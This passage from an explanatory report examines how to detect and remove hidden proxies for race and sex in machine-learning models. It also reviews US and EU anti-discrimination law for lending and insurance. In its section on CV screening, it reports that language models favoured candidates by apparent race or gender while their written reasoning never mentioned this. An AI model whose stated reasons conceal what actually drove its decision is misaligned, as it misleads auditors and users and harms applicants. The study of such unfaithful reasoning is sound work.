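Nonlinear information about the group can survive linear erasure. Suppose the activations are the answers in the 200-input example, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Members of group A average 110 yes answers and members of group B average 90. Linear erasure shifts all of a person's values by the same amount so that they average 0.5. For someone with 110 yes answers, each yes becomes 0.95 and each no becomes −0.05. For someone with 90, each yes becomes 1.05 and each no becomes 0.05. Everyone's total is now 100, so a score that adds up the values no longer differs between the groups. But the original count can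 still be worked out from a single value, since only someone with 110 yes answers has a value of 0.95. A nonlinear probe or a later layer of the network could therefore recover the count and identify the group 92% of the time, as before.

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found an early real case of gender information surviving an attempt to remove it. Language software often represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Earlier researchers had "debiased" such vectors by removing the direction that separates words like "he" from words like "she". Gonen and Goldberg trained a nonlinear classifier on the debiased vectors of some of the words that had been most strongly associated with either gender. It identified the original association of the others with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before debiasing. Words stereotyped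 as female, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", still had similar vectors, so gender was encoded in the relationships between words as well as in the deleted direction.

Erasure can also remove too much. In 2022, Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved that a probe is likely to rely partly on features that are only correlated with the attribute, even when the attribute's own features would give perfect accuracy. Removing whatever the probe uses then damages those other features.

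For example, suppose one activation encodes race and another encodes disease. Group A averages 1 point higher than group B on the first and, because the disease is more common in group A, 0.5 points higher on the second. The network's output depends only on the second. Erasure equalizes the two groups' averages on both activations, so the 0.5-point gap in the output disappears. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the network used the race activation.

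### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally assume is impossible. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and still worked well on images from other hospitals.

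The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were detecting. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. Models that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Black patients have higher bone density on average, but when the researchers removed that information by dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still about 0.95.

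The networks could still predict race from degraded images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 by 4. The AUC fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 when the researchers added noise, and to between 0.64 and 0.72 when they blurred the images. Networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture. According to the preprint *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), radiologists couldn't tell that some of these filtered images were X-rays.

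The team could not trace the signal to any part of the body. When they covered the regions that a feature attribution method highlighted, the AUC was still at least 0.67. In the preprint, they also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC for identifying white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Using only one square gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 if it came from the top row and 0.60 to 0.75 if it came from the bottom row.

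A single pixel carries almost no information about race, like one input in the 200-input example, but a ninth of the image can carry nearly as much as the whole. The information is repeated across the image, so deleting a region removes little of it.

Race may be harder to detect in other kinds of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) used heart ultrasound videos. Their networks predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less well and did not generalise well across institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably inferring race from other known differences between the patients.

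### Whether disease models use race

The preprint also describes a probe trained on the activations of a disease-detection network. The probe identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had learned features related to race.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference by training the same kind of probe on four networks. The table shows the probes' AUCs for identifying each racial group in 127,118 X-rays.

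| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned about patients' race from X-rays, but its activations reveal race as well as the disease network's do. The features it uses to distinguish ordinary objects also help distinguish patients by race. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses an attribute. "Necessary" is a little too strong for a linear probe, because a network could use information that such a probe misses.

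They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. It predicted disease about as well as the original network, and it encoded race mainly along different directions from disease. This suggests that race adds little to disease detection, but it doesn't rule out some use of race. The original network was less likely to detect fluid around the lungs in Black patients who had it. That difference remained after the researchers resampled the test data to balance age, race and how common the disease was.

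*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also reports networks that both encode race and show gaps between groups, in chest, eye and skin images. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger test, which measures whether fairness gets worse as a protected attribute becomes easier to read from the network.

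In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used activations from general-purpose networks to predict ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs, for 60,518 patients. They then removed one attribute at a time from the activations by linear erasure, retrained the final classifier and measured how far its AUC fell.

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Fall in AUC for predicting findings |
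|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The classifiers depended most on heart failure, although it was the hardest of the three attributes for the probe to detect. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patients' records predicted the size of the fall better than the probe's AUC did, and explained about half the variation in it.

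Removing race also had almost no effect on the racial gap in accuracy. The difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups averaged 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. When the researchers removed heart failure and another heart condition instead, the gap grew to 0.079. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between groups in how common the findings are and how they appear on X-rays.

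This is good evidence that a classifier can do without the linear information about race, but weaker evidence that the original classifier did not use it. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so the new version could use correlated information instead. They also measured accuracy, and a classifier could use race to shift one group's scores without becoming much more accurate. Finally, much of the information remained after linear erasure, when a nonlinear probe could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91 and sex with an AUC of 0.97. Some of this may be an artefact, because the method subtracts a different amount for each group and a nonlinear probe may detect the shift.

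### What happens when removal works better

Even thorough removal may not make a model fair. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared methods that force activations to have the same distribution in every group, which should defeat nonlinear probes as well. If a model depends only on such activations, it must flag the same share of each group. When the outcome is more common in one group, this causes errors. If a share $\pi_0$ of one group has the outcome and a share $\pi_1$ of the other, the groups' error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ satisfy

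$$e_0+e_1\ge|\pi_0-\pi_1|$$

For example, if 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

The table shows results for Dutch census data, Taiwanese credit data and X-rays showing fluid in the lungs. The researchers had removed half the positive cases from one group in each dataset to create larger differences between the groups.

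| Data | Activations | AUC of best probe | AUC for the task | Gap in share flagged | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Original | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Group removed | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Taiwan credit | Original | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Taiwan credit | Group removed | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| X-rays | Original | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
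| X-rays | Group removed | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the credit data, removing the group information made the model less accurate and nearly doubled the gap in error rates. The X-ray results are an exception, because both gaps shrank and accuracy hardly changed. Removal was also less complete there, and Parikh and colleagues suspect that the benefits in earlier studies came from similarly incomplete removal.

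They had more success with a milder method that matches the groups only among people with the same true outcome. In the credit data, this reduced the gap in error rates from 0.08 to 0.01 and left the AUC at 0.75. A lender can't know an applicant's outcome in advance, but it can use past outcomes during training.

### Language models that screen CVs

Removal tests are easier to interpret when people differ only in the protected attribute. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, arranged this by changing the names on real CVs to suggest that a candidate was Black or white, or male or female. They then told language models not to discriminate and asked them whether to interview each candidate.

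With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The differences persisted when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from one company's description.

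In another test, the researchers removed identifying details and added membership of a college's alumni group. Even without names, models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An employer that deleted only names would not remove this preference.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models for race and gender, and asked a language model to review it, but found no mention of either as a reason. They then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

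To remove the bias, the researchers needed access to the models' activations, so they used four models with downloadable weights. At each layer, they computed the average activations for each group from a separate set of artificial examples. They took the difference between these averages, scaled it and used the result as a direction $u$ for race or gender. While the model read a CV, they shifted its activations $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

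$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u$$

This reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

The experiment provides much stronger evidence than a probe could that the models use these directions. The CVs were otherwise identical, so the bias could not come from real differences in qualifications. Changing only the chosen directions nearly eliminated it. The researchers had found these directions without using colleges, yet changing them also reduced the bias linked to college membership. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college, although colleges also differ in prestige.

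However, names and colleges are strong clues, and the study did not test whether the method works when hundreds of details in a CV each reveal a little about race. A direction can combine many faint clues if the network has already combined them, but it may miss clues that the network uses separately. Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier method, by Nguyen and Tan, reduced racial bias in two smaller models by about half but generalised poorly to differently worded prompts.

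### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the attribute it was trained to find. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into a large number of candidate concepts, called latents, without being told what to look for. It converts the activations $x$ into latents $z$ and then tries to reconstruct $x$:

$$z=\sigma(W_1x+b_1),\qquad \hat{x}=W_2z+b_2$$

The function $\sigma$ sets many values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many latents at once. Ideally, each latent then represents one recognisable idea, and an auditor can search for latents that represent race or sex.

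In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents to two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. They ran the models on hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and looked for the latents that best predicted whether patients were Black or white. In both models, the top latent responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds, a hidden association that an auditor would want to find. On its own, this latent predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

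The researchers then increased the latent's value and asked the models whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a latent for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations. These results show that the latent can affect the output, but an artificial increase may be larger than any that occurs in normal use.

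Setting the latent to zero helped with a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. The share fell to 64% when they asked the model to avoid stereotypes, and to 46% when they instead set the latent to zero.

The method worked much less well on real notes. The models gave different answers when the researchers changed only a patient's stated race, but removing seven or nine race-related latents had no effect on that difference in three of five tests and little effect in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected in one. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be more dispersed in realistic tasks, and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, an auditor would have to decide whether a latent for a medical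 condition was really "race information in disguise", just as they would have to decide whether an input was a proxy for race.

Researchers also have trouble measuring which autoencoders are best at removing such signals. In one standard test, they train a classifier on deliberately biased data, such as a dataset in which every doctor is male. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on this test could fall as an autoencoder's training progressed. On artificial data where the true concepts were known, better autoencoders got lower scores when many latents were removed. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder can isolate gender.

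Choosing latents with a probe can miss some that affect the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect a probe implied for each latent with the effect of removing it. Among latents whose removal had a noticeable effect, the probe implied little or no effect for 37% in GPT-2 and about 29% in two Gemma models, but only 4% in Llama 3.1. Almost all of these latents were inactive at the last position in the text, where the probe read the activations.

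### Single neurons and backup copies

Some researchers have returned to studying individual neurons, each of which produces one activation. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) explains that the field largely abandoned this approach because a neuron can mix several meanings and findings did not carry over between studies. But it also points out that reading neurons directly doesn't require training a second model, and that researchers can remove neurons to test what they do.

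Recent evidence on how easily neurons can be interpreted is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's calculations as compactly as the latents of sparse autoencoders. But *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. An auditor who labelled that neuron from a few examples could easily miss part of what it does.

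For a diffuse signal, groups of neurons are more promising. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for such groups automatically and tests whether each one is necessary and whether it is sufficient. A group is necessary if removing it substantially changes the model's next-word predictions. It is sufficient if the predictions stay largely the same when the researchers keep it and remove the other neurons of the same type in the group's layers.

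Testing neurons together matters because a network can store the same information in more than one place. Suppose two neurons each produce 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and the next layer uses the larger value. A probe can read group membership from either neuron. Removing one changes nothing because the other still supplies the same value, so an auditor who tested them separately would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both would eliminate the gap between groups A and B, but the auditor would first have to suspect that the two neurons duplicate each other.

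## What the law asks an investigator to prove about inputs

An investigator who has screened a model's inputs, measured a gap between groups and run the model on altered records still has to match the evidence to a legal claim. For some claims, the gap is enough to require the lender to justify its model. Others require proof that someone meant to discriminate, which is hard to show when a training algorithm combined the inputs.

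| Claim | What the investigator has to show | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit, under the 2026 federal rule | Neutral inputs work as proxies, and someone designed or applied them to help or harm a group | Yes |
| US mortgages, disparate impact | A policy causes a group gap and has no good justification, or a less discriminatory alternative exists | No |
| Colorado insurance | External data correlates with the attribute and hurts a group more than its link to losses warrants | No |
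| EU direct discrimination | Worse treatment on the ground of the attribute or something inseparable from it | No |
| EU indirect discrimination | A neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage without justification | No |

### The 2026 rule on credit

Until July 2026, US credit regulation recognised both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, called the disparate impact standard the "effects test". Under this test, a lender could justify a disparity only if the practice causing it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well with a smaller disparity.

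The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed that test. The agency published the rule on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July. Lenders remain liable for neutral criteria only if those criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics.

Most of the methods in an audit provide no evidence of the lender's intent. A joint screen can establish only that the inputs reveal race, and changing a set of inputs can establish only that the score depends on them. In the 200-input example, even if an investigator proved that the score predicts nothing except group membership, the claim would still fail without evidence of what the lender was trying to do.

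Evidence of intent may exist when the proxy is a single input. If a lender added ZIP code to its model after a meeting about which neighbourhoods to avoid, the minutes would help to prove the case. There may be no such meeting behind a diffuse proxy, because the developer supplied hundreds of inputs and the algorithm set the weights to fit past repayments. Perhaps nobody knew what the combination revealed. But if a developer deliberately searched for harmless-looking inputs that together reproduce race, finding that set could help to prove intent.

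The case is harder when a lender discovers the proxy later and keeps using the model, much as some auto lenders in the CFPB's January 2025 report kept inputs that their own analysis had flagged. It is unclear whether that would now count as intention. In the 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that foreseeing an effect on women was not enough, but it was interpreting the Constitution, not the credit act. A claimant might cite a passage where the CFPB calls reckless disregard for the law "a form of intentional behavior". That support is weak, because the passage concerns punitive damages and a lender can ignore a racial gap while believing that the law allows it.

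This uncertainty gives lenders a reason not to test their models for proxies, because a lender that never tests creates no record that it knew about one.

Statistics may still help prove intent. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment. It declined, saying that courts are best placed to decide what evidence is sufficient. A large gap that serves no business purpose might support an inference of intent. But if a lender trained its model to predict default, an obvious innocent explanation for a gap is that the inputs made the predictions more accurate.

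### The dispute over the credit act

The CFPB bases its rule mainly on the wording of the credit act. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and relied heavily on a phrase that makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. That phrase refers to the consequences of an action. The credit act forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no language about consequences in it.

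Another part of the 2015 decision is harder to reconcile with the rule. The Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the housing act's mortgage-lending section, which has no phrase about consequences and resembles the credit act. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. It argues that the credit act's exemptions, by contrast, protect only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The exemptions do differ in this way, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after passing the original section.

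The agency also has policy reasons. It worries that lenders afraid of disparate-impact claims will adjust their policies with race in mind, which it thinks raises constitutional problems. It also worries that the threat of liability discourages innovation.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that regulators and courts have read the act as covering disparate impact for 50 years, and that Congress amended the act several times without ruling this out. It also argues that Congress took the words "on the basis of" from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report supports this view. It cites *Griggs* as a guide and says that courts and agencies may consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The CFPB considers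 the report insufficient without support in the act's text, and adds that *Griggs* used "because of" and "on the basis of" interchangeably.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two have assumed, without deciding, that the act allows them. The CFPB's reading of the act is plausible, but since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so a judge could reject it.

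Many of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and some argued that disparate impact matters most for automated models because intent is so hard to prove. The CFPB answered that the law still covers proxies and pretexts, and that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hinder the use of AI to expand credit. The law's coverage of proxies helps applicants when someone chose the proxy, but not when a diffuse proxy harms them by accident. The CFPB accepts that unintended effects will have no remedy under the act, and says Congress made that choice.

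### Two lawsuits and no ruling before 2027

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued on 27 May 2026 in the federal court in Washington. One of the three is SolasAI, whose software was part of FinRegLab's test of explanation tools. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the credit act and that the CFPB did not follow proper procedure. They did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect while the case continued (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The judge scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027. According to the same legal blog, the loser is likely to appeal, and the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

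A second suit followed on 29 October in the federal court in Massachusetts. As Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the plaintiffs are the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations, represented by the National Consumer Law Center and one other organisation. The plaintiffs challenge the end of the effects test, the narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants, and new restrictions on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

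Other federal agencies have also pulled back from enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Federal Trade Commission stopped in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

### Mortgages and state law

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims because of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. The act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans secured by a home. In January, the US housing department, HUD (2026), proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations, and it later explained in a notice that this would leave the courts to interpret the act. The change would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

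A diffuse proxy fits this theory much better, because the investigator can challenge the model instead of its inputs. The 2015 decision requires a claimant to identify a policy that causes the disparity, and using a scoring model to approve loans looks like a policy. A lender might object that the claimant should isolate the responsible input. In employment cases, US law explicitly allows a claimant to treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no equivalent provision, but the reasoning suits a score in which each of 200 inputs contributes 0.5% of the gap.

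For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, claimants must rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may still violate state law. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. One commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged because states and private claimants could still sue.

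Those programmes need data on race. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using "proxy analysis", which here means estimating applicants' race. The agency declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and that one input, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to test its models and change how it governed them. The allegations never went to trial, and the college default rate is a single named input that a reviewer could question. The settlement therefore gives little guidance on how the state would prove a case involving a proxy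 spread across many weak inputs, although a duty to test models for disparities would apply there too.

### Insurance in Colorado and New York

A 2021 Colorado statute restricts insurers' use of external consumer data, such as credit histories and purchasing habits, and of models built on it. It treats the use of "one or more" such sources as unfair discrimination if three conditions hold. The data must correlate with a protected attribute, its use must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome must exceed the data's reasonable correlation with insurance losses and costs. The statute doesn't require intent, and because it covers "one or more" sources, an investigator can consider a set of inputs together.

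The third condition could excuse a diffuse proxy. In the 200-input example, the true difference in risk between the groups is 10 points, and the blind model reproduces 6.7 of them. An insurer could argue that the outcome does not exceed the difference in losses, even though the model predicts risk only by inferring each person's group. To rebut this argument, an investigator would need evidence that the inputs predict losses only through group membership, which requires refitting the model within each group.

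Colorado introduced governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. The rules require insurers to document how they oversee and test external data. A 2023 draft on testing proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from names and addresses. They would examine individual external inputs only if they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates between racial groups. If a proxy were spread across many inputs, the first test would reveal the gap, but the review of individual inputs could then find nothing to remove.

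New York's insurance regulator took a similar approach in a July 2024 circular, which interprets existing law. It expects insurers to show that external data doesn't serve as a proxy for a protected class in a way that leads to unlawful discrimination. It also expects them to check whether a model has disproportionate adverse effects, explain any they find, and search for a less discriminatory alternative. The circular suggests several measures, including the adverse impact ratio and the "drivers of disparity", which insurers can estimate with Shapley values. If a proxy were spread across many weak inputs, an insurer could submit a list of drivers in which every input looked trivial. The check for adverse effects and the search for alternatives would be much more informative in that case.

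### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law also distinguishes two theories, neither of which depends on intent. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected attribute, and a company usually can't justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

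Using a proxy can count as direct discrimination if the proxy is inseparable from the attribute, as pregnancy is from sex. Weerts and colleagues developed their separate tests of proxy capacity and proxy use for such cases. A diffuse proxy would probably not meet this strict standard of capacity. Even the 200 inputs identify the group correctly only 92% of the time, so a court would be unlikely to call them inseparable from group membership.

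Indirect discrimination is more promising, partly because of the rules on proof. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. In its 1989 *Danfoss* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Danish pay system so opaque that employees couldn't tell how each criterion had affected their wages. The Court held that if women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. By the same reasoning, a claimant challenging a credit model would not have to identify the responsible inputs. The claimant would still need evidence of a gap in outcomes between groups, and in Europe data on ethnicity is often missing.

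The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly addresses the shortage. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, may exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be adequate, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The provision helps developers run a joint screen or measure a gap, but it doesn't give the same permission to outside investigators like the journalists in Rotterdam, who had the model but no ethnicity labels.

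The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under its original text, both provisions apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, by up to 16 months for uses such as credit scoring.

### Reasons given to refused applicants

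US lenders must give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. The 2026 rule left this duty unchanged, as NCLC notes. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. One accepted method is to pick the inputs on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. For a linear model, this amounts to picking the inputs with the most unfavourable SHAP values.

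European applicants can ask for more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to a regulator or court, which decides what the applicant may see. An investigator could learn more from that disclosure than from the explanation.

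Such explanations are meant to help people understand or challenge decisions made about them. They can reveal a crude proxy, for example if many letters list the default rate at an applicant's college. They are poor evidence about a diffuse proxy because each covers one person, includes only the strongest inputs and doesn't show what any input reveals about race or sex. The main reason given for a decision can also change when the lender retrains its model, as happened in Caraker and colleagues' simulation.

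Suppose the lender in the 200-input example refuses everyone with more than 100 yes answers. It would refuse about 91% of group A and 7% of group B. For a refused applicant with 110 yes answers, the four reasons could be any of those 110 equally important answers, and any four account for only 0.67 points of predicted risk. If the software breaks ties at random, someone who collected every letter would find each of the 200 inputs cited at the same rate in both groups, even though group A was 13 times as likely to be refused.

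The type of explanation the Court of Justice suggested would not help much either. The applicant with 110 yes answers would have been approved with ten fewer, and there are about 47 trillion ways to choose which ten to change. The lender could name any of these sets and accurately tell the applicant how to get the loan, without revealing anything about the group gap.

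## Choosing between reviewing inputs and testing outcomes

A regulator can't find a diffuse proxy from letters to individual applicants, so it has to examine the model as a whole. It can ban certain inputs, cap how well the inputs jointly predict a protected attribute, or make lenders document their feature attributions. It can also test outcomes by running every lender's model on a standard population, a fixed set of applicants whose race and sex the regulator knows, or require lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives.

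| Requirement | Data and access | What it can detect | Likely errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden inputs | Names and definitions of the inputs | Plain proxies, such as ZIP code | Misses diffuse proxies; bans some useful inputs | Cheap to check, but models may lose accuracy |
| Cap on joint prediction | Inputs and group labels for a sample of people | Any set of inputs that reveals the group | Flags models that don't use the information | One extra model per attribute; lenders may have to drop useful data |
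| Documented attributions | The model and a sample of applicants | Single inputs with large effects | Misses diffuse proxies; rankings vary with the tool and with retraining | Moderate, mostly staff time |
| Outcome test on a standard population | A way to run the model, plus all its inputs and group labels | Any gap large enough to measure | Can't separate proxies from real differences in risk | High to set up, low for each further model |
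| Duty to search for alternatives | Training data, group labels and the ability to retrain | Gaps that another model would reduce | Misses alternatives if the lender barely looks | High for lenders, who must build many models |

In the 200-input example, the blind model would comply with any plausible list of forbidden inputs, and its documentation would list 200 attributions of 0.5% each. A cap on how well the inputs predict group membership could catch it, since their AUC is 0.98. But the same cap would reject the score with no gap, because it uses the same inputs. An outcome test would distinguish the two. A lender that refused everyone with more than 100 yes answers would have an adverse impact ratio of about 0.1.

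That ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. A lender that refused only people with more than 120 yes answers would approve about 93% of group A and almost everyone in group B. The ratio would be 0.93, well above the usual warning level of 0.8, although the score hadn't changed. A regulator would need to test several cut-offs, or compare average scores as well.

The standard population must include a value for every input that any lender uses. Lenders with a thousand alternative variables would have to supply many of those values themselves, so the regulator would depend on the companies it was testing. Including enough people is a smaller obstacle. With 1,000 applicants per group and approval rates of 40% and 50%, the difference would be more than four times its standard error.

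### Gillis's "input fallacy"

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that regulators should judge lending algorithms by their results. Traditional fair lending law scrutinises inputs, and the fallacy is to expect that excluding some of them will make an algorithm non-discriminatory. In *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020), Gillis lists four approaches that make this mistake: excluding protected characteristics, excluding their proxies, limiting algorithms to pre-approved inputs, and using statistics to neutralise the effect of protected characteristics.

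Part of the argument is that a flexible algorithm can reconstruct an excluded characteristic from other inputs. Excluding the characteristic can also widen gaps between groups. Gillis distinguishes inputs that accurately record existing disadvantage, such as lower pay caused by discrimination at work, from inputs that measure people badly. Suppose that credit records omit rent payments and that more members of one group rent. Renters' records would then understate how reliably they pay. A model that uses each applicant's group as an input could partly correct for this, but a model without that input may not be able to. Gillis and Spiess warn that forbidding inputs can increase price differences between groups.

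Gillis argues that restricting lenders to a short list of approved inputs also sacrifices a lot of accuracy and entrenches the status quo, because with better predictions lenders could give credit to people they have so far excluded.

The argument against relying only on a list of forbidden inputs is convincing. The evidence on the size of these effects is weaker, because Gillis's hypothetical lender uses old Boston mortgage applications and simulated defaults. The argument also leaves open what an outcome test should compare. Gillis discusses comparing similarly situated borrowers and looking at incremental change, such as whether a new algorithm widens the gap. Deciding who is similarly situated brings back the dispute about inputs. If people are similar only when all 200 of their answers match, the blind model passes because it treats those people identically.

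### What input review does better

A reviewer can find an obvious proxy in minutes by reading the names of a model's inputs. For example, a reviewer can easily question the use of the average default rate at an applicant's college, which featured in the Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, before the model scores anyone. An outcome test might detect the resulting gap between groups without showing that one replaceable input caused much of it.

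Reviewing inputs can also uncover intent, which has mattered more for US credit since the 2026 federal rule. Results alone can even hide intent, as they would at Datta and colleagues' hypothetical bank, which disguises its reliance on ZIP codes.

Another advantage of reviewing inputs is that a lender can do it before it has records of who repaid. Sharma criticises the definition often attributed to the Federal Reserve partly because, under it, whether an input is a proxy depends on the outcome being predicted. Sharma's test uses only the input and group membership, so a lender can apply it once and reuse the result. The test still requires data on the protected attribute, or estimates of it, which only a review of input names and documents avoids.

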